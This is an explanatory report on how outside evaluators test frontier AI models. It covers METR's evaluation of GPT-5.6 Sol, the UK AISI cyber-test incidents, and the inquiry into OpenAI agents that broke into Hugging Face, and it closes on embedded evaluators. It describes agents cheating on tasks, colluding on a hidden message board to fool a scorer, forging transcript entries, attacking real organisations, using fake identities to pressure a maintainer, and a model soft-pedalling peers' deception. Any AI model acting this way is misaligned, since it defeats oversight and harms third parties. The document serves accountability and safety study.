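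Lucas Sato, answering readers' questions about METR's report on GPT-5, listed what OpenAI had removed from it: details of a checklist on which OpenAI had answered METR's questions, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of these cuts affected the conclusions.

The other case was a review of OpenAI's method for testing whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model it was about to let anyone download. Under the scope OpenAI set, recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. It only partly met the recommendation to set clear criteria for deciding when a model has dangerous capabilities. METR's draft review had compared the published version of OpenAI's paper with an earlier one on this point,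 but OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because early drafts were confidential. METR's published review still criticizes the missing criteria, but it omits the comparison, which was evidence on a point where METR and OpenAI disagreed.

### What METR could tell about GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR also received a guide to running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

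METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. But GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the time horizon it calculated depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs where the model cheated.

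| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Cheating had also affected the estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, by about a factor of two. According to OpenAI's playbook, that estimate fell from 13 hours to about 6 when METR removed the runs with cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was more than twentyfold. Measurement has remained difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

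METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is only partly independent of OpenAI.

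METR could say less about the model's intentions because it had concentrated on capabilities, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk for the time being. From its own tests and incidents that OpenAI reported to it, METR knew that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and in some cases tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught so much bad behaviour, it would probably catch worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. A future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

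The argument is reasonable, but it means that neither good nor bad behaviour in a test can settle the question. METR concluded that nobody can rule out such concealment with a traditional pre-release evaluation, and that ruling it out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

According to a note on independence at the start of the report, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an "informal understanding" that the team would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. OpenAI describes its reviews slightly more broadly, as checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts require approval without limiting the grounds for refusing it, so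 METR was relying on OpenAI's restraint.

### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

OpenAI published advice on how outsiders should test models a month before the GPT-5.6 Sol report. It wants every report to state whether the claim being tested is about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another model. OpenAI says evaluators should describe the software around the model and how much computing power they used. They should also check for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, answers the model had already seen in training, and deliberate underperformance.

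One of the playbook's examples comes from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately score badly if a high score might block its release. The model didn't, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in the versions of the test without that incentive. Someone who saw only the model's answers would have thought the result much more reassuring than it was.

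Most of this is sound advice, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example of the openness it recommends. The advice also leaves OpenAI with a large role in tests of its own products. The company gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex. This is technically reasonable because a model often does worse in a stripped-down setup. But an evaluator who always follows the guidance will mostly find what the developer already knows how to find.

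### Four companies in one risk report

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026, examined companies rather than a single model awaiting release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used the models. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped structure and negotiate the agreements.

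METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies would stop them. To test what the agents could do, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure.

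METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if the results were easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort.

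METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The publication terms also differed from those for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says it could state its overall conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Such assessments can also take place at regular intervals, which relieves the pressure of a launch date and covers models that a company uses but never sells.

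### The UK institute's access and results

AISI is part of the UK government, but like METR, it has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticized this reliance and the lack of any link between AISI's tests and regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes the criticism.

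UK AISI can still get deep access to models. In an account of its early lessons, it asked for a helpful-only version of each model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to fine-tune, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. It also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, since the logs would reveal the questions. By 2026 it could turn off the filters that normally stop models from helping with cyberattacks.

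In its test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that got the model to produce forbidden material across the malicious requests in the test, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI reports this in its playbook, which says that a test of protection against experts should use the strongest attack a real expert could mount, but that a tester with an unrealistically large budget might exaggerate the danger.

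Like any red teaming, this test did not measure how many criminals could have done the same, and OpenAI had supplied the malicious requests. AISI considers the science not yet mature enough for an outside evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

### The tests that went out of bounds in July 2026

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organizations on the internet for about three days. Staff stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines within about an hour.

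UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks that the institute had asked agents to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took actions beyond the permitted scope, 19 in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online.

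In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and it had turned off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed the task had no solution within the rules. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and some systems that were off limits, but it did not cover what they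 could do on the open internet. AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

A second incident came to light the next day. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the site. OpenAI (2026) describes this as a mistake about what was part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and found no impact beyond the site's own data. It also reported related incidents with other developers' models.

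### Tighter conditions for outside testers

On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how to identify high-risk evaluations, agree on their scope, and assess requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly to report an incident. AISI had told OpenAI about the July events six days after discovering them.

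Two weeks later OpenAI tightened security in its own research environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied its strictest security to all cyber-related work and to Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking ability. Many projects stayed paused until they met the new standard. These rules cover OpenAI's own systems. The 4 August announcement gave outsiders a list of conditions under review but no final limits.

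The security case for stricter conditions is strong. The people whose software and website the agents attacked had never agreed to take part in a test. Evaluators are also attractive targets because they have access that the public lacks. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. Its first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

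Tighter rules could also make the tests less informative. With the filters on, a tester can't measure what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole the model. Without internet access, she may underestimate what a real attacker could do. And if OpenAI decides case by case who may lower the safeguards, it controls how thoroughly outsiders can test the model.

The July failures were mostly failures of containment, which can be improved without much reducing scrutiny. AISI is introducing finer control over which parts of the internet agents can reach, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that a task is solvable. It can do all of this and still use helpful-only models and disable filters. Moving the tests back inside the companies would not clearly have been safer, since OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that same month.

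AISI also planned to ask METR for an independent review of its incident. So few people can do this work that evaluators end up reviewing each other. METR has the right expertise, but it lists AISI among its partners.

### Independence and the next invitation

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to invite the evaluator back. METR's standing depends a good deal on what it can say about the newest models, so it has a reason to avoid offending the companies that supply them, even if no company ever threatens it. AISI would keep its public funding if it were not invited back, but it would lose early access to the models.

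METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If a developer shuts METR out, it can still test a model once the public can use it, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues used public models. But by then it would be too late to influence the release, and METR would probably lose access to the raw reasoning and the answers to its questionnaire.

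There is some evidence against the simple version of the worry, that critics lose their access. METR publicly criticized OpenAI for not publishing its danger thresholds, and OpenAI still invited it to test GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards and still got GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off. But the criticism and the test result were embarrassing at most. It would be a much harder test if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, based on evidence that only the developer could clear for publication. Published reports also can't show what an evaluator decided not to write.

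OpenAI responds that outside testers use their own methods and that their pay never depends on the results. This addresses the concern about payment better than the concern that testers need the developer's invitation. AISI has argued that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest and from choosing which risks to examine. AISI can choose its own tests, but the developer still decides whether to give it a model to test.

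The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The note on GPT-5.6 Sol likewise warns against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR thinks it is worth trying out the methods now, without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR is candid about these limits, but the public still lacks the check that a headline about independent testing might lead people to expect.

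Publication terms have since begun to change. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), though it removed nothing. Newer terms allowed METR to disclose, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

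Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, thinks people talk about verifying and auditing as if the science were more advanced than it is. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, even an independent evaluator's verdict is of little use to readers who can't see the evidence behind it, and nondisclosure agreements tend to keep that evidence private.

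A law could end developers' control over whether outsiders test their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a British regulator that can compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and step in when it finds harm. In the United States, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* used METR's findings to argue that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that after the July incidents the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. Compulsory access would not settle who decides whether to publish findings, and a government can have its own reasons to withhold them, such as national security.

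## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an AI agent a program with a known weakness and tells it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

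OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

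OpenAI then brought in METR to study how the agents had behaved. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, to join them. On 26 August Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI released its own report the same day.

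### Seven questions and a long list of exclusions

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they write down, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
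7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions closely follow a list that METR had already published for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was fair because ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the intended weakness.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the agents' first unauthorized message boards, which appeared during training in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine:

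- how the behaviour arose in training, or how to correct it
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the break-in had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of the models, as in its ordinary evaluations. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days of work on OpenAI's premises.

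OpenAI let the investigators outline the scope and terms of their work, and could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also made changes to structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on their drafts. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

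### How two days became six

The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and part of the agents' main message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, but the copy arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

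On their second visit, the investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had transcripts of roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When the investigators repeated the test on their third visit, they could match 99 of 100 messages to an agent.

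Outsiders who depend on a company for evidence can rarely check that evidence this way. The test can't detect messages deleted before OpenAI copied the board, but it did show that the first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. In response, OpenAI handed over most of the rest.

By the end the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Semafor compared the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the team learned only on the second-to-last day how far the agents had gone to manipulate their own records. An inquiry limited to the original two days would have missed this.

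### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators were surprised to find that the agents had searched Hugging Face for clues about how an automated scorer would judge their work. Cotra had assumed that they broke in to steal the answers to their tasks, but within hours of the first messages on the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Most of their joint effort went into finding ways to fool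 that scorer. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed an interest in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

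In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Another declined to take part because the activity was malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, although the same agent had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

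Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. "Recruiter" agents sought out those with little computing budget left and pressured them to take part.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, in which the record showed one command but the computer had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests.

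### Weaknesses in the evidence

The investigators could not question or run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators' account of why the agents acted rests only on what the agents happened to write down. With the model, the investigators could have rerun a task after telling it that nobody would read its transcript, and seen whether it still tried to break into anything.

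The investigators also had no direct access to the systems that held the evidence. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign to the contrary. But agents could have changed or deleted messages on the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that stored it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely, since every attempt they saw had failed, but they couldn't rule it out.

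The false entries raise a similar doubt about the transcripts, since investigators could easily spot crude forgeries but would miss perfect ones. Wijk and colleagues reply that if agents had progressed to perfect forgeries, they would expect to see some cases in between. That inference is reasonable for the period they studied, but weaker for the days after 13 July, when the agents got deeper into OpenAI's systems.

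The investigation's biggest weakness was its reliance on a model to read the transcripts. Three investigators couldn't get through 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages. In one case it overlooked a large part of the data behind a chart, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the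 submission.

Greenblatt "semi-jokingly" called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model. That would have reduced the risk of a model covering for similar models, but OpenAI would have had to show its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own computers and avoided that problem, though it would have been less capable.

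### Two reports on the same incident

OpenAI's report covers far more. It describes how the problem began in training, where agents sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. It also recounts the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and lists the company's planned repairs.

OpenAI also disclosed warning signs it had missed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios put these failures in the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agreed terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response from the inquiry, so outsiders could not have uncovered the failures themselves.

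On the seventh question, OpenAI's evidence was better than the investigators'. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly supports the view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for other ways to pass.

The two reports disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Cotra told Axios that they were like students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. The difference affects what a developer should fix. If the agents were after answers, securing the answers better would help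 a good deal. If they were trying to defeat whatever checks their work, the developer also has to worry about every other check that relies on the same records.

The reports also differ on whether the tampering worked. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators found false entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them, and they believed that a scorer checking for cheating would have used the same kind of transcript. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report establishes whether they do. Without the outside report, the public would have had only OpenAI's more reassuring account.

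The outside investigators also published much more raw material. OpenAI's report contains a hypothetical example of a message between agents, while Wijk and colleagues printed dozens of real ones, along with the agents' reasoning. Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. The investigators didn't reproduce them in full either, but they established that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness, so the agents were not simply doing as they were told.

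OpenAI deserves some of the credit for what the public learned. It revealed the message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, three weeks before either report. It also gave the investigators the evidence that allowed them to contradict the company.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators but criticized the terms of the investigation. One reader called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the agents' takeover of the company's own systems. Another objected to OpenAI's power over the text and over future invitations, writing, "This cannot be called an independent report in any sense". If so, OpenAI was getting publicity for independence that the investigation lacked.

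A third critic argued that METR should have asked for records from before the events it was studying, and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. The investigators had seen one transcript from 26 June in which an agent came across a message board already in use, so the agents had been working together before those events. Another reader added that METR had some leverage because OpenAI had already announced METR's involvement.

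Wijk and colleagues say they accepted the terms partly because they saw great value in getting in early, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. METR's work also depends on good relations with companies, and the investigators didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that the last two considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

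The admission supports the critics' main point, since METR had the next invitation in mind when it chose its words. But the charge that the inquiry was not independent at all goes too far. The investigators chose their own methods, showed that their first evidence was incomplete, and published findings that conflict with the company's account. However, they did not control the questions or have the final say over what the public could read.

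If the investigators had withdrawn, they might have embarrassed OpenAI into offering better terms. But OpenAI had no obligation to let anyone in, so the public might have been left with only the company's report, without even a limited outside inquiry.

### What an accident investigator can demand

One of the critics on LessWrong wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The Board is an independent federal agency, funded by Congress, that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Airlines and manufacturers can't decide whether the Board investigates, which week of events it studies, or which questions it asks.

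Federal law allows the Board's investigators to enter an accident site, examine wreckage and records, and subpoena documents and testimony. The Board alone decides how to test the parts it recovers. It must handle trade secrets carefully, but it can publish them when public safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment. OpenAI, by contrast, could remove a passage from the METR report simply because the information wasn't public.

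The Board still relies on the companies it investigates, usually inviting the manufacturer and the airline to contribute technical staff because they know the aircraft best. But it keeps their lawyers out of this work, and it writes the analysis and the finding of probable cause itself. The investigators' dependence on OpenAI's researchers was therefore normal, but it was unusual for the company under investigation to set the limits as well.

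The Board makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation has to answer those addressed to it, but the Board cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Federal law also keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. An AI developer that invites METR to investigate has no such protection for METR's report, which anyone suing the developer can also read.

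The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what it thought investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes these needs, most of which went unmet.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
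| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, since training was out of scope |
| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None |

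METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR also wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, which would help determine whether they form a wider pattern. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 cases in which agents at the big developers acted against their users' intentions.

An NTSB for AI would need some powers that the NTSB itself doesn't. Crash investigators can usually recover the aircraft or its wreckage, but a developer can delete a model or restrict access to it within hours. A law would therefore have to require companies to preserve the model and let investigators run it somewhere secure. The law would also have to specify which incidents to investigate, since they can be harder to notice than a plane crash. OpenAI took a week to realize that its agents had attacked another company.

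### What followed

By 25 July, before the investigators arrived, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. In its report, OpenAI promises to isolate tests more tightly and widen its automatic monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning, alerting staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Designing a monitor to catch an incident is easier after studying that incident, and the terms prevented METR and Redwood from judging whether the repairs would work on the next one.

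Cotra doubts that security alone can solve the problem. She told Axios that relying on stronger test environments was a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months, and she called for rules that apply to every company. In an essay giving her personal views, she suggests that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months. She also fears that future agents will try to fool human investigators as well as a scorer. An inquiry like this one, which depended on agents recording their plans openly, would then find much less.

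Unlike METR and Redwood, a plaintiff in a lawsuit can demand internal documents and question employees under oath without relying on the developer's goodwill, and can ask what the company knew before an attack. The terms of the investigation largely excluded that subject, so OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June is more directly relevant to it than anything in the investigators' report.

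Still, a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an accident investigation. Each side looks for evidence that helps it win, much of what they exchange may stay confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone publicly establishes why the agents behaved as they did. The risk of being sued may also make a developer's lawyers more reluctant to give investigators access.

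## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had to negotiate their terms, learn the company's systems and request evidence in batches, all within a few weeks. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. American law already gives bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and meat inspectors the right to work on the premises of the businesses they check. METR ran the first embedded assessment at a frontier AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents.

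On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also records general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Over the next two months, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements with particular evaluators, though the access they offered differed considerably.

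### What a finished model cannot show

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Most of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, which tests tied to a public release would not have covered. Anthropic has disclosed three similar cases, in which its internal models got onto the internet through badly configured cybersecurity tests and broke into the live systems of three organizations.

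The danger also depends on how a company uses a model. An agent that can only edit a test file is less worrying than the same agent with the passwords to the training cluster. An evaluator who has only the model can't see which passwords the agents hold, whether the monitors cover every agent, or whether anyone reads the alerts. A developer could build a replica of its systems for outsiders to test, but Charnock and colleagues point out that they would struggle to verify that it matched the original, and that it would need constant updating.

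Testers who see only the finished model can also miss problems that began in training. Suppose that the company behind the imaginary chatbot trains it on programming tasks, using a faulty automatic grader that gives full marks to programs that trick it. Halfway through training, the chatbot writes in its reasoning that it will trick the grader. By the end, it still does so but no longer mentions it. A tester who gets only the final version sees programs that appear to work and nothing suspicious in the reasoning. With access to the halfway checkpoint and the grader, the tester can see that the chatbot learned to trick the grader, and why.

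There is some evidence that training can change models in this way. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model said it suspected a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one kind of training. Final tests are still useful for learning how the public version behaves, and they need far less access, but outsiders can't learn from them what the developer rewarded during training.

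### Anthropic's evaluators and the money for Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

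Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic responds that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Developers would pay into a pooled fund and someone else would choose the evaluators, so a company could not get rid of a critic by ending their contract.

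This explains why Anthropic is paying an evaluator, but not why it chose one with such a strong interest in Claude's success. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI and uses Claude heavily itself, so a damning report on the model would be awkward. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, and a rule about dependence doesn't address that.

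The arrangement with METR is different because METR takes no fees from developers. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their findings. They have company computers, a place to work, and access to almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

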